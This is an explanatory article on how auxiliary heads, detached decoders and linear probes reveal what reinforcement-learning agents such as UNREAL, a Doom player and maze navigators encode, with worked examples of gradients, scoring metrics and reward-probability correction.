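# What auxiliary prediction heads and probes reveal about reinforcement-learning agents

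## How a network that learns from reward can be read

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Most recent agents compute their actions with a neural network. When an agent plays a shooting game, hundreds or thousands of numbers inside its network change from moment to moment, and none is labeled as the player's position or the nearness of an enemy.

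Researchers have two main ways to find out what a network's internal activity encodes. They can give the network extra outputs that predict or control something other than the game's reward, and train these along with the rest of the network. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) did this for an agent named UNREAL. Or they can fit a small separate predictor to the activity of a trained network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used this method to look for human chess concepts in a self-taught program. Both methods can provide evidence about whether an agent has a world model, meaning an internal representation of the state of its environment and how that state changes. They provide less direct evidence about the agent's goals.

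### From observation to action

An agent and its environment interact in a loop. The environment supplies an observation, such as a frame of video, and the agent outputs an action, such as fire, turn left or step forward. The environment then changes and returns a new frame and a reward, perhaps +1 for a hit and 0 on most other steps. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a beginner's guide to reinforcement learning, uses "state" for a complete description of the environment and "observation" for what the agent receives, which may be only part of it. For example, a frame of a shooting game doesn't show an enemy who has just stepped behind a wall.

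The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a function that gives every available action a probability in every state: 60% fire, 30% turn left and 10% step forward, say. Learning adjusts these probabilities so as to raise the return, the total reward still to come. Most algorithms count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

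return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it arrives on the next step and as 8.1 if it arrives two steps after that. The value function estimates the average return from the present situation, assuming the agent keeps following its policy. Many algorithms also use this estimate in training. When an action brings more reward than the value function predicted, the algorithm makes that action more probable in similar situations.

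In agents that play from pixels, one network often computes both the policy and the value function. Jaderberg and colleagues started from a typical design. Each frame passes through convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image and turn pixels into features such as edges and shapes. The features enter a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent layer that computes a new list of numbers at every step from the current features and its previous list. The list can therefore still hold information about the enemy behind the wall after the enemy has left the screen. Two small output stages, or heads, each take this list as input, and one converts it into action probabilities while the other converts it into a value estimate.

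The agent state is the set of activations from which the agent computes its action. In a recurrent agent, these activations depend on everything the agent has received and done so far. A network for a board game usually doesn't need recurrent memory, because its input already describes the whole position.

### One error signal, followed backwards

Both heads use all the layers before them, so researchers call those layers a shared body. An extra output changes the agent only if training uses that output's errors to adjust the body.

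Neural networks learn by backpropagation. A loss function expresses the error of a prediction as a number. The algorithm works backwards from the output, layer by layer, computing how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose that a programmer adds a third head to the shooting agent, to predict the answer to "is an enemy visible?", and that the game engine supplies the right answers during training. A toy version with one weight per layer is enough to show what happens. The shared body multiplies its input x by a weight w, which gives the agent state h. The new head multiplies h by its own weight v and turns the result into a probability p with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An enemy is in view, so the right answer is y = 1. Under the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, the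 two gradients (the rates at which the loss changes with each weight) are:

- for the head's own weight v: (p − y) · h
- for the shared weight w: (p − y) · v · x

Let x = 1, w = 0.5 and v = 2. Then h is 0.5, p is σ(1) = 0.73, and p − y is −0.27. One learning step of size 0.1 moves v from 2 to 2.013 and w from 0.5 to 0.554. The policy also takes h as input. If it fires with probability σ(3h − 1), this step raises that probability from 62% to 66%, even though the agent has received no reward.

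The policy changed only because the head's error passed through h to w. Programming libraries have an instruction, usually named "stop gradient", that blocks this path. The head still receives the value of h, but its error does not pass back to h.

### Three kinds of readout

An auxiliary head is an extra output that learns together with the agent and has no such cut. Its loss joins a weighted sum:

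total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ × auxiliary loss

A tutorial by RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's research institute, explains that the extra task is meant to improve the shared layers, which are trained on the errors of every head. The number λ sets how much the extra task counts. If λ is too large, the shared layers adapt to the extra task at the expense of the game. In the usual design, the policy doesn't use the extra head's output, so it can benefit only through better features in the shared layers.

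A detached decoder also learns while the agent learns, but a stop gradient prevents the decoder's training from changing the agent. Das, Carnevale and colleagues built one in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (2020). It starts from the agent's LSTM activations, takes in an English question about the room and outputs a one-word answer.

A probe is a small predictor fitted after the agent has been trained. The researcher freezes the agent's weights, runs the agent through many situations, records its activations along with the right answers, and fits the probe to predict the answers from the activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares its probes to thermometers, which measure something without influencing it. It also uses the word for detached decoders, so a paper that reports "probing"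 may mean either.

In the toy network, one learning step on the enemy question has these effects, leaving aside whatever the reward itself teaches:

| | Auxiliary head | Detached decoder | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the readout learns | With the agent | With the agent | After the agent |
| Readout weight v | 2 → 2.013 | 2 → 2.013 | 2 → 2.013 |
| Shared weight w | 0.5 → 0.554 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of firing | 62% → 66% | 62% | 62% |

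A detached decoder must keep adjusting because its input features change as the agent learns, whereas a probe is trained on fixed features and on situations the researcher chooses.

If all three readouts reach the same high score on the enemy question, the auxiliary head's score shows that the network can encode visible enemies when trained to do so. Without the head, the same network might not encode them. The other two scores show that something other than the readout's own training made the information available. Often that is the reward, but the agent of Das and colleagues is also trained on the errors of an auxiliary network that predicts later observations. Whatever the question decoder recovers may therefore owe more to that prediction task than to the reward.

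### Probes and their scores

Most probes are linear. For a yes-or-no concept the usual choice is a logistic probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

The probe's weights define a flat boundary in the space of possible agent states, with "enemy" on one side and "no enemy" on the other. For a quantity such as the distance to the enemy, linear regression uses the same weighted sum without converting it to a probability. As Alain and Bengio point out, fitting a logistic probe cannot get stuck at a false optimum, so unlucky fitting cannot explain a low score. A high score can still mislead, because a probe that uses thousands of activations may fit its examples by accident. Careful researchers therefore score it on situations they left out of the fitting.

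Accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is rare. If enemies appear in 5% of frames, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 95% of the time. AUC, short for "area under the curve", avoids this problem by measuring the chance that the probe scores a random frame with an enemy higher than a random frame without one. If three frames with enemies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two frames without enemies score 0.5 and 0.2, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 83%. Random guessing gives 50%, as does the probe that always outputs "no" if ties count as half.

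For quantities the common score is r², the share of variation that the predictor accounts for:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

If enemies stand 2, 4 and 6 metres away and the probe outputs 3, 4 and 5, the squared errors add up to 2. The squared deviations of the true distances from their mean add up to 8, so r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A predictor that always outputs the mean scores 0, and a bad predictor can score below 0 on new data.

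These numbers mean little without a comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language research, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Two useful comparisons are a probe on the raw input and a probe on a copy of the network with random weights, because even random layers can make a property easier to read. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%. Hewitt and Liang proposed a third comparison in 2019, which is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its original score may reflect its ability to memorise.

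### Present and accessible

The pixels of a frame already determine whether an enemy is visible, so what does it mean to find that fact again deeper in the network?

Information theory gives a strict answer about quantity. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Let E be the presence of an enemy, O everything that the agent has received and done so far, and h the agent state, which a deterministic network computes from O. The data processing inequality then says:

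I(E; h) ≤ I(E; O)

Computation can preserve or lose information about the enemy, but it cannot add any. An LSTM may hold more of this information than the current frame because it has processed earlier frames, but never more than the whole history.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the activations of BERT, a language model, contain exactly as much information about grammar as the input sentence does, provided that no two sentences produce the same activations. They argued that if a probe is supposed to measure the amount of information, researchers should use the most powerful probe available. From a perfect probe, researchers would learn about the language but nothing about the network.

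A network can change how easy information is to extract. Suppose a figure on the screen is an enemy when its team colour differs from the player's. Let a = 1 if the player is red and b = 1 if the figure is red, with each 0 otherwise. Together, a and b determine whether the figure is an enemy, yet if all four combinations are equally common, every linear probe on a and b has an AUC of exactly 50%, whatever its weights. Now let one layer compute the product ab as well. The sum a + b − 2ab equals 1 for an enemy and 0 for a friend, so a linear probe on the three numbers is perfect, even though the product adds no information that a and b didn't already contain.

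Ease of extraction matters to the agent too, because its policy head, like a linear probe, is often little more than a weighted sum. Pimentel and colleagues agreed that "ease of extraction" was a sensible thing to look for, but complained that the field had no rigorous measure of it. The one possible exception they named was *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which defines information relative to a family of permitted predictors, as how much the data improves the best prediction that family can make. An encrypted message, for example, contains the sender's plans in principle but is useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting it creates usable information, even though it adds none in Shannon's sense. If the permitted predictors are linear and the target is a quantity, the measure reduces to r², up to scale. A linear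 probe therefore measures how accessible a concept is to a simple decoder, and a low score doesn't rule out that the information is present in a form that needs a more complex decoder.

### Four questions for every case

1. What can be read? The answer should name the concept, the layer, the score and the comparison. A concept that a probe recovers equally well from the raw input says little about the network. Nor does a list of readable facts amount to a full world model, which must also represent how the situation will change.

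2. Did the readout's own training put the information there? For an auxiliary head it may have, and the way to find out is to train the same agent without the head and fit a probe to it. For a detached decoder or a probe the answer is no, though another auxiliary head on the same agent may be responsible.

3. Does the agent use the information? Belinkov treats this as the main weakness of probing, since a probe establishes a correlation and the network may ignore what the probe finds. He cites experiments in which language models encoded properties that were of no use for their task, and others in which researchers erased a readable property and performance did not necessarily drop much. The direct test is an intervention: change the activations so that the probe's output flips from "enemy" to "no enemy", and see whether the agent stops firing. In one language experiment of this kind the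 change did improve the model's handling of grammar, so probes sometimes find what a network uses.

4. What does the result imply about goals? By itself, very little. An agent that encodes a nearby enemy may attack it, run from it or pay it no attention. The value function comes closer, but it estimates reward under the conditions of training, and several goals can fit the same reward. If enemies in training always stood beside the ammunition, an agent that heads for enemies and one that heads for ammunition would look alike and earn about the same. Telling them apart takes a situation in which the two goals call for different actions, or an intervention that changes which of the two the agent heads for.

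## UNREAL: predicting reward and controlling pixels

UNREAL's extra outputs come from an older idea that a machine's knowledge of the world could consist of predictions about its own sensor readings. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) tried this on a wheeled robot. Its definition of a prediction fits most of what UNREAL learns, and the main objection to its approach also applies to UNREAL.

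### Knowledge as a collection of predictions

An ordinary value function estimates the reward still to come. Sutton and colleagues kept the mathematics but let the designer replace the reward with any signal the robot can measure. They named the result a general value function. It has four parts:

- a policy, meaning the behaviour that the prediction assumes
- a signal to add up at every step
- a rule for when to stop adding
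- a final amount to add at the end

Suppose the robot needs to know how soon it will hit an obstacle. The assumed policy is to drive forward, the signal is 1 on every step, the sum stops when the front proximity sensor passes a threshold, and the final amount is 0. The value is then the number of steps left before the obstacle.

Horde consists of many small learners, called demons, each of which learns one general value function. A prediction demon estimates what will happen under a given policy, while a control demon learns a policy that maximises its signal. All the demons learn at once from whatever the robot does. In one experiment, the robot spun at random for 100,000 steps while eight control demons each learned to maximise a different sensor's reading. The researchers then gave each demon control of the robot in turn, and all eight performed close to the best possible. *Acquiring a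 Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time* (Modayil, White and colleagues, 2012) describes a robot that made thousands of accurate predictions ten times a second.

In this scheme, a prediction is true to the extent that it matches what the sensors later record, so nobody has to label anything. One demon's output can also serve as another demon's signal. For example, one might learn whether the agent is near an obstacle, and a second might use that output to learn whether following a wall to its end leads near an obstacle. *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021) argues that such layers of predictions may be the right way to represent abstract knowledge. Sutton and colleagues admitted that they had made only "suggestive comments" about how an agent would use its predictions.

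### Accurate but useless

Kearney and Pilarski (2019) pointed out in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* that a prediction can be accurate without anticipating change. They had two learners predict the elbow angle of a robotic arm over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. One learner's output rose and fell ahead of the angle. The other learner's output only followed the current angle, but it had the lower error.

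For example, suppose a robot touches a wall for one continuous stretch of a 100-step run, and the task is to predict the touch sensor's next reading, 1 or 0. An estimator that repeats the current reading is wrong twice, when contact begins and when it ends, so its squared errors add up to 2. Another estimator outputs 0.8 before every step with contact and 0.2 before every step without. It anticipates both changes, but it is off by 0.2 at every step, so its squared errors add up to 100 × 0.04 = 4. Anyone choosing by error alone would pick the first estimator, even though it never predicts a change.

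*What's a Good Prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2020) describes an agent in a walled pen in Minecraft that learned to predict whether it would touch something if it reached out. One version of the predictor used 100 pixels from the agent's view. The other had a single constant input, so its output could only follow recent touches. The constant version accumulated less error. The researchers then used each version's output as the target for two further predictions, about what the agent could touch after turning left or right. The predictions built on the constant version were badly wrong, such as when they indicated a wall on the left while the agent was turning away from it. Even then, the error scores of the two sets were hard to tell apart.

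Kearney and colleagues proposed a different measure that combines the size of a predictor's weights with how far those weights have settled. It separated the useful predictor from the useless one, but only in a room simple enough for the researchers to know the right answers. They argued more broadly that a prediction's error is weaker evidence of its usefulness than its performance when something else depends on it. A good score on an auxiliary head's own task is therefore weak evidence that the head has given the agent anything useful.

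### One agent, four losses

In Horde, every demon had its own weights and used fixed features, so learning one prediction could not improve the features available to another. In UNREAL (short for "UNsupervised REinforcement and Auxiliary Learning"), Jaderberg and colleagues connected the extra outputs to a shared body to improve its features.

The underlying agent learns by A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a method in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and update one network. Each frame of 84 by 84 pixels passes through two convolutional layers and a layer of 256 units into an LSTM with 256 cells. The LSTM also receives the previous action and reward. A replay buffer stores the latest 2,000 steps of play, and three additional losses draw on it:

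L(UNREAL) = L(A3C) + λ(VR) · L(VR) + λ(PC) · Σ L(Q, c) + λ(RP) · L(RP)

L(A3C) trains the policy and the value function on fresh experience, with a small bonus for keeping the policy varied. VR stands for value replay, PC for pixel control and RP for reward prediction. The sum is over the cells c of a grid laid over the image. Jaderberg and colleagues set the weights for value replay and reward prediction to 1, and tried weights between 0.01 and 0.1 for pixel control in their three-dimensional games. Every target comes from frames, actions and rewards the agent already receives, whereas a Doom agent of the same year learned from the game engine's record of whether enemies were on screen.

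### Pixel control

The pixel-control head covers the central 80 by 80 pixels of the frame, divided into a 20 by 20 grid of cells, each four pixels wide. A cell's reward is the average absolute change in its pixel values since the previous frame. For every action a and cell (i, j), the head outputs an action value Q(a, i, j), which estimates the total discounted change in that cell if the agent takes action a now and then acts to change that cell as much as possible. The three-dimensional games have 17 actions, so the head outputs 6,800 values per step. It computes them from the LSTM's output with a deconvolutional network, which expands a small map of features into a larger grid.

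Training uses Q-learning, which moves each action value towards a target built from n observed rewards and the network's own estimate of what comes after them:

target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ · max Q(a′, i, j)

The maximum is over all actions a′ available after the n steps. For example, with n = 1 and γ = 0.9, if turning left changes a cell by 0.3 and the best action value afterwards is 2.0, the target for turning left is 0.3 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.1. The target uses the value of the best actions for that cell after the turn, even if the agent does something else.

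High action values from the pixel-control head don't show what the agent is about to do, let alone what it wants. If the agent is in a corridor, three steps from an apple worth a point, spinning on the spot would sweep the walls across its whole view. In most cells, the highest value might therefore belong to a turn, while the policy puts nearly all its probability on stepping forward. Both outputs could be correct, because the action values estimate what 400 pixel-changing policies could achieve, and none of those policies controls the agent.

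If the values correctly separate actions that will change part of the view from actions that won't, the network encodes how the agent's actions affect what it sees, which is part of a world model. This information is coarse because each value is a single total over many future steps. An approaching opponent and a sliding wall can produce the same total, and the walls and floors in these games also shimmer and pulse. Training the head may also have put the information in the network, since the head's errors adjust both the LSTM and the image layers.

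### Reward prediction, and a probability of 90% that means 8%

The reward head takes three consecutive frames and classifies the reward on the next step as positive, negative or zero. Each frame passes through the agent's convolutional layers. The head then joins the three outputs and passes them through its own 128-unit layer. It bypasses the LSTM because Jaderberg and colleagues wanted to keep the task simple and concentrate its effect on the image features.

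So the head's output cannot show what the agent remembers. Suppose the agent saw the goal ten seconds ago and its LSTM still encodes that the goal is around the next corner. If the last three frames show only a blank wall, the head may give "zero" a high probability, but this isn't evidence that the LSTM has lost the goal's location. A correct "positive" does show that the image layers encode some visual sign of reward, such as an apple right in front of the agent.

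The head's output also needs a correction before anyone reads it as a probability. Rewards are rare in many of these games, so a head trained on ordinary play could nearly always be right by predicting zero. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore split the replay buffer into rewarding and non-rewarding parts and sampled equally from both. This inflates the head's probabilities of reward, but it doesn't bias the policy or the value function, because nothing else in the agent uses the head's output.

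To see by how much, suppose we simplify the output to "reward" or "no reward", and 1% of steps in real play bring a reward. Then 10,000 steps include 100 with a reward and 9,900 without. Suppose also that a certain view precedes 9% of the rewarded steps and 1% of the others. When training draws equally from both groups, this view comes before a reward nine times out of ten, so a well-trained head outputs 0.9. In real play, the same view comes before 9 rewarded steps and 99 unrewarded ones, so the chance of a reward is 9/108, or about 8%.

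In general, if q is the head's output and b is the true share of rewarded steps:

true probability = q·b / (q·b + (1 − q)(1 − b))

| Head's output | True probability when 1% of steps bring reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

The formula assumes that the head's probabilities are accurate for the balanced sample. With all three classes, the correction multiplies each output by the class's true frequency, divides it by the class's frequency in training, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two classes, the correction doesn't change the order of the outputs, so the AUC stays the same. The raw output can rank moments by how likely a reward is, but it overstates the probability.

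### Value replay and feature control

Value replay trains the existing value function further on stored 20-step sequences and adds no output. These sequences are sampled without a skew towards rewards, so the correction for skewed sampling doesn't apply to the value estimates. The estimates are still of total reward, so they don't separate the apple from the exit or show which one the agent is heading for.

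Jaderberg and colleagues also tried feature control, in which the pseudo-reward is the activation of a unit in the network's second hidden layer. The head learns to maximize the activation of each of that layer's 2,592 units (32 × 9 × 9). The results were encouraging but preliminary on the one level they reported, and the final UNREAL agent omits feature control. The head would be hard to interpret as a readout, because it estimates how strongly the agent could activate features whose meaning nobody has established.

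### What the extra losses did for the scores

The main tests used Labyrinth, a set of first-person games based on the shooter Quake III. Its 13 levels involve collecting fruit, finding goals in fixed or newly generated mazes, and playing laser tag against the game's own bots. On average, the plain A3C agent reached 54% of an expert human's score and UNREAL reached 87%. The median more than doubled, from 45% to 92%, but the mean did not, although Jaderberg and colleagues say it did. UNREAL also needed only about a tenth as many steps of play to match A3C's best performance. These averages come from the three best runs at each point in a search over training settings, so a typical run would do worse. UNREAL was, however, less sensitive to those settings than A3C.

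On 57 Atari games, UNREAL's mean score was 880% of the human score and its median was 250%. This gap suggests that very high scores on a few games account for much of the mean.

In a smaller experiment on three Labyrinth navigation levels, Jaderberg and colleagues compared auxiliary targets by adding one extra loss at a time to the A3C agent and retuning the settings for each. Learning to control pixel changes worked best, followed by predicting the immediate changes and then reconstructing the input image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to worse final scores than plain A3C. They hypothesized that reconstruction uses too much of the network to represent irrelevant parts of the image, while rewarding objects are rarely in view. An agent's state may therefore be a poor basis for choosing actions even if a decoder can reconstruct the whole scene from it.

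The score comparisons show that the losses helped the agent learn, but not what the agent state came to contain. Jaderberg and colleagues displayed the heads' outputs in a video but did not test them as evidence of knowledge. They also didn't fit probes to the plain A3C agent to find out what it encoded without the heads. DeepMind reused pixel control and reward prediction in its Capture the Flag agent, and researchers did fit probes to that agent.

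More recent results show that such losses can still help, but their effect depends on the task. In a simulated water maze, a standard navigation test for rodents, *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that auxiliary tasks with categorical answers improved the final policies but slowed early learning, the reverse of what reconstruction did in Labyrinth. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a loss for predicting the network's own later features helped strongly in some simulated control tasks and hurt in others. *NASDAQ* (2026), which presents a learning algorithm of that name, compares results with and without auxiliary losses on five simulated robots. One loss raised the mean normalised score from 1.55 to 1.79, and adding another left it at 1.78. Most of the robots benefited, especially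 a hopping robot whose score rose from 1,700 to 2,856, but a running robot's score barely changed.

### How auxiliary losses change the agent state

Why should learning to predict one thing change what a network encodes about another? Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, worked out an answer for a simplified agent. Its representation is a table Φ with a row of features for each state of the environment, and every head computes a value as a weighted sum of those features. The heads learn by temporal-difference learning, which moves the value of each state towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. In the limit of infinitely many heads with fixed random weights, and with no reward at all, the features change over training time t as follows:

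Φ(t) = e^(−t(I − γP)) · Φ(0)

Here P contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's policy, and I is the identity matrix.

Consider two rooms, A and B, with two squares each. On every step the agent has a 45% chance of landing on each square of the room it is in, and a 5% chance of landing on each square of the other room. Let γ be 0.9, and let one feature start at 1 on a single square and at 0 everywhere else. The equation then gives:

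| Training time | Square A1 | Square A2 | Square B1 | Square B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.217 | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

By time 5 the feature has almost stopped distinguishing the squares within a room and clearly distinguishes the rooms. Each square's value moves towards the values of the squares that usually follow it, which are mostly in the same room. A probe for the agent's current room would succeed on this feature, because training the heads put that information there without any room labels or rewards.

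The last row of the table shows that without rewards, all the features shrink towards zero. Lyle and colleagues warned that agents' representations risk collapsing in this way in games with rare rewards. In their equations, heads that predict the returns from randomly generated reward functions prevent the collapse. When they added such heads to an agent for Atari games, it generally did well where rewards were rare, including in the notoriously difficult *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it was unstable in *Seaquest*.

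Their equations hold the heads' weights fixed. When they trained the weights too, as any practical agent does, the features developed differently. The analysis also assumes that the heads evaluate given policies, whereas pixel control's policies keep changing as they improve. The analysis explains how auxiliary losses can make the agent state encode an environment's layout, but we can't use it to predict what UNREAL's state contains.

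Rafiee, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning*, tested how the choice of policy affects an auxiliary task's usefulness. They trained a network on auxiliary tasks alone, froze its features, and then trained a new network on those features to do the main task. This design separates the benefit of the features from any other benefit of the extra losses, but it differs from UNREAL, where everything learns together. On two classic control problems and two small grid worlds, pre-training on most auxiliary tasks was better than no pre-training. When the targets were changes in the observation, tasks that involved maximising the change, as pixel control does, usually helped most, even though the agent would not go on to behave that way. Predicting changes under the main task's own policy did well in the grid worlds but was less useful, or even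 harmful, in the control problems.

Neither study tested whether the agent had learned a particular hidden fact. Allchin (2026) did, in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, using small artificial tasks where the right answer is always known. In one task, the agent and the environment write a binary number together. Each digit is equally likely to be the agent's choice or a random draw, and the agent earns a reward only if the finished number is divisible by 5. To play well, the agent must keep track of the remainder when the number so far is divided by 5, which it never observes directly. Allchin scored a linear probe for this remainder by how much more accurate it was than always guessing the most common remainder.

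When reward was the agent's only useful signal, the probe beat that baseline by 14 percentage points. Allchin then added a symbol to each observation that revealed the remainder 10% of the time and was random otherwise. The margin rose to 38 points without an auxiliary head, and to 47 with a head that learned to predict the symbol. On sequences much longer than those in training, the head also raised performance from 0.61 to 0.80 of the best possible. Most of the new knowledge thus came from the richer observations, and the head added a smaller but useful part. If Allchin had tested the symbol only with the head, readers might have credited the head with all of the improvement.

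Allchin also trained a head to predict the true remainder. For division by 2 or 3, the head added almost nothing to the reward, because the agent had already learned most of what it needed. For division by 11, the agent's probe margin without the head was only 31% of its margin with the head. These results come from a preprint by a single researcher, with small networks and five training runs per condition, so the exact figures may not carry over to agents that play from pixels.

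## Doom and maze agents: heads trained on labelled game state

UNREAL's extra outputs learned from frames and rewards the agent already received. In the same year, two other teams trained heads on labelled facts: whether an enemy is on screen, how far away the walls are, and whether the agent has been in this place before. These heads are much easier to interpret than thousands of pixel-control values. But training a head to predict a labelled fact may itself put that fact into the network.

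### Teaching a Doom player to detect enemies

Lample and Chaplot (2016), in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that plays deathmatches in the shooter Doom from the screen image alone. Players score by killing opponents. The first version was a deep recurrent Q-network, in which convolutional layers process each frame and an LSTM uses the result to compute a value for every action. This agent kept firing whether or not an enemy was in front of it. A small penalty for using ammunition didn't change this, and a large one stopped the agent from firing at all. Lample and Chaplot suspected that the network couldn't detect enemies accurately.

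They modified the game engine to report which kinds of object were visible in each frame, and used just one of these labels: is an enemy on screen? The new network works as follows:

1. Two convolutional layers process a colour frame of 108 by 60 pixels.
2. The LSTM takes their output and computes the action values.
3. A separate layer of 512 units takes the same output and passes its result to the head, which estimates the probability that an enemy is visible.
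4. Training minimises the Q-learning loss and the head's prediction loss together.

The LSTM never receives the labels as input. The labels can affect it only by changing the convolutional layers, and the trained agent plays without them.

The head reached about 90% accuracy within a few hours, while training the whole agent took up to a week. Lample and Chaplot don't report how often enemies were on screen, so we can't compare this figure with the score for always giving the more common answer. They found that detection accuracy correlated with final performance, and used it as an early check on their settings. For example, accuracy levelled off at 70% without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training.

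Adding the head more than doubled the agent's best kill-to-death ratio after 65 hours of training, from below 2.0 to above 4.0. These results are for play against the game's built-in bots on a familiar map.

### Why a separate detector didn't help

Lample and Chaplot also tried a separate network that detected enemies and passed its predictions to the LSTM as an extra input on every frame. This agent played no better than the original. If the original had lacked only information about enemies, the extra input should have helped. The separate network couldn't improve the convolutional layers that the agent itself used, so Lample and Chaplot concluded that sharing those layers was decisive.

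This makes sense, because an agent needs to know where an enemy is in order to aim, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't include that. To detect enemies, the convolutional filters have to respond to them wherever they appear on the screen. The LSTM receives these responses from every part of the image, so it also gets information about position. But the evidence is thin, because Lample and Chaplot give no scores for this variant. They also give no accuracy for the separate detector, so poor detection could also explain the failure.

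In the finished player, the head's output does affect behaviour directly. When the head detects no enemy, or the agent runs out of ammunition, a second network takes over and explores the map. Adding this network raised the kill-to-death ratio from 3.12 to 6.94 on maps the agent hadn't trained on. The second network can't explain the earlier gain from the head, because that comparison used only the fighting network.

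Researchers usually have to intervene on an agent to find out whether it uses a decoded fact, but here the programmers built the connection in. Flipping the head's output from "enemy" to "no enemy" would hand control from the fighting network, which is rewarded for kills, to one rewarded for collecting items and covering distance. This doesn't show how the fighting network uses the enemy information in its own LSTM.

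### Depth and familiar places

Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, trained agents in three-dimensional mazes. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and moves the agent to a new starting place, and it must then find the goal again. Pieces of fruit earn 1 or 2 points. In some mazes the goal is in the same place in every episode. In others it moves between episodes, so the agent has to find it in each new episode and then remember where it was.

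Their navigation agent has two stacked LSTMs and also takes its velocity, previous action and previous reward as input. They added two kinds of head to this agent.

The depth head predicts which of eight distance bands each point in a coarse 4-by-16 grid falls into. The labels come from the software that renders the maze. One version of the head uses the convolutional features and another uses the upper LSTM.

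The place-recognition head predicts whether the agent has returned to a place it has visited, which roboticists call loop closure. The label is 1 if the agent is within about one square of an earlier position and has been more than two squares away in between, so standing still doesn't count. Mirowski and colleagues computed these labels by adding up the agent's velocity over time, so an agent that receives its velocity could in principle compute them too. In a large maze the head reached an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of predicted returns that are real with the share of real returns that the head detects, and a perfect score is 1. Some of the false alarms came when the agent was only a few squares from a place it had visited.

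Depth prediction sped up learning in all five mazes. In the large maze with a moving goal, the area under the learning curve was 37.0 for the navigation agent without auxiliary heads and 82.1 for the agent that predicted depth from its upper LSTM. With reward prediction, an auxiliary task from UNREAL, it was 68.3. The best agents with depth prediction matched or beat an expert human in the two mazes with fixed goals, and reached 91% and 59% of the human score in the two with moving goals.

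As in Doom, training the network to predict the information helped more than supplying it as an input. An agent that predicted depth from the colour image did better than one that received both as inputs.

### Decoding the agent's position

Mirowski and colleagues also tested whether their agents encoded their own location. They trained a linear decoder to identify the agent's current square from the activations of the last LSTM. It was a detached decoder, like the one Das and colleagues built, so its error signal did not reach the agent.

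They compared the navigation agent that predicts depth with a plain agent that has one LSTM and no heads. The table gives the decoder's accuracy and the game score for the best agent of each type:

| Maze | Position accuracy, plain agent | Position accuracy, depth agent | Score, plain agent | Score, depth agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 88.6% | 95.4% | 110 | 122 |
| Large, fixed goal | 80.4% | 94.0% | 155 | 202 |
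| Small, moving goal | 51.1% | 85.5% | 66 | 91 |
| Large, moving goal | 33.4% | 72.4% | 51 | 109 |
| I-shaped | 87.8% | 62.3% | 203 | 269 |

We can't tell how much of the difference in position accuracy came from the depth head. The depth agent also had a second LSTM and additional inputs, including velocity, which is very useful for keeping track of position. Mirowski and colleagues don't report position accuracy for the navigation agent without heads.

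Training time also matters. In the large maze with a moving goal, doubling the plain agent's training raised its position accuracy from 33.4% to 64.1% without an auxiliary head. Mirowski and colleagues stress that this was still below the accuracy of the depth agent trained for half as long, and take this as evidence that the auxiliary task does more than speed up learning. The depth agent's extra inputs and second LSTM could also explain the gap. Either way, information that seems to be missing from an agent trained on reward alone may appear with more training.

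In the I-shaped maze, the depth agent scored higher even though its position was harder to decode. The goal is in one of four arms, and the same sequence of turns leads to diagonally opposite arms. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that a good policy therefore doesn't need to distinguish the two halves of the maze. When they plotted the LSTM activations of a related agent with both kinds of head, the four goal locations formed two main clusters, while the plain agent's formed four. So an agent can play better while encoding less about its exact position, if the lost detail doesn't affect what it should do.

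### Circling or heading straight for the platform

In *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk compared otherwise identical agents with and without auxiliary tasks. Their simulated pool is a flat square with a hidden platform near one corner. The agent receives the colour and distance of the wall along 12 lines of sight, and in the main experiments its only landmark is a small poster on the north wall.

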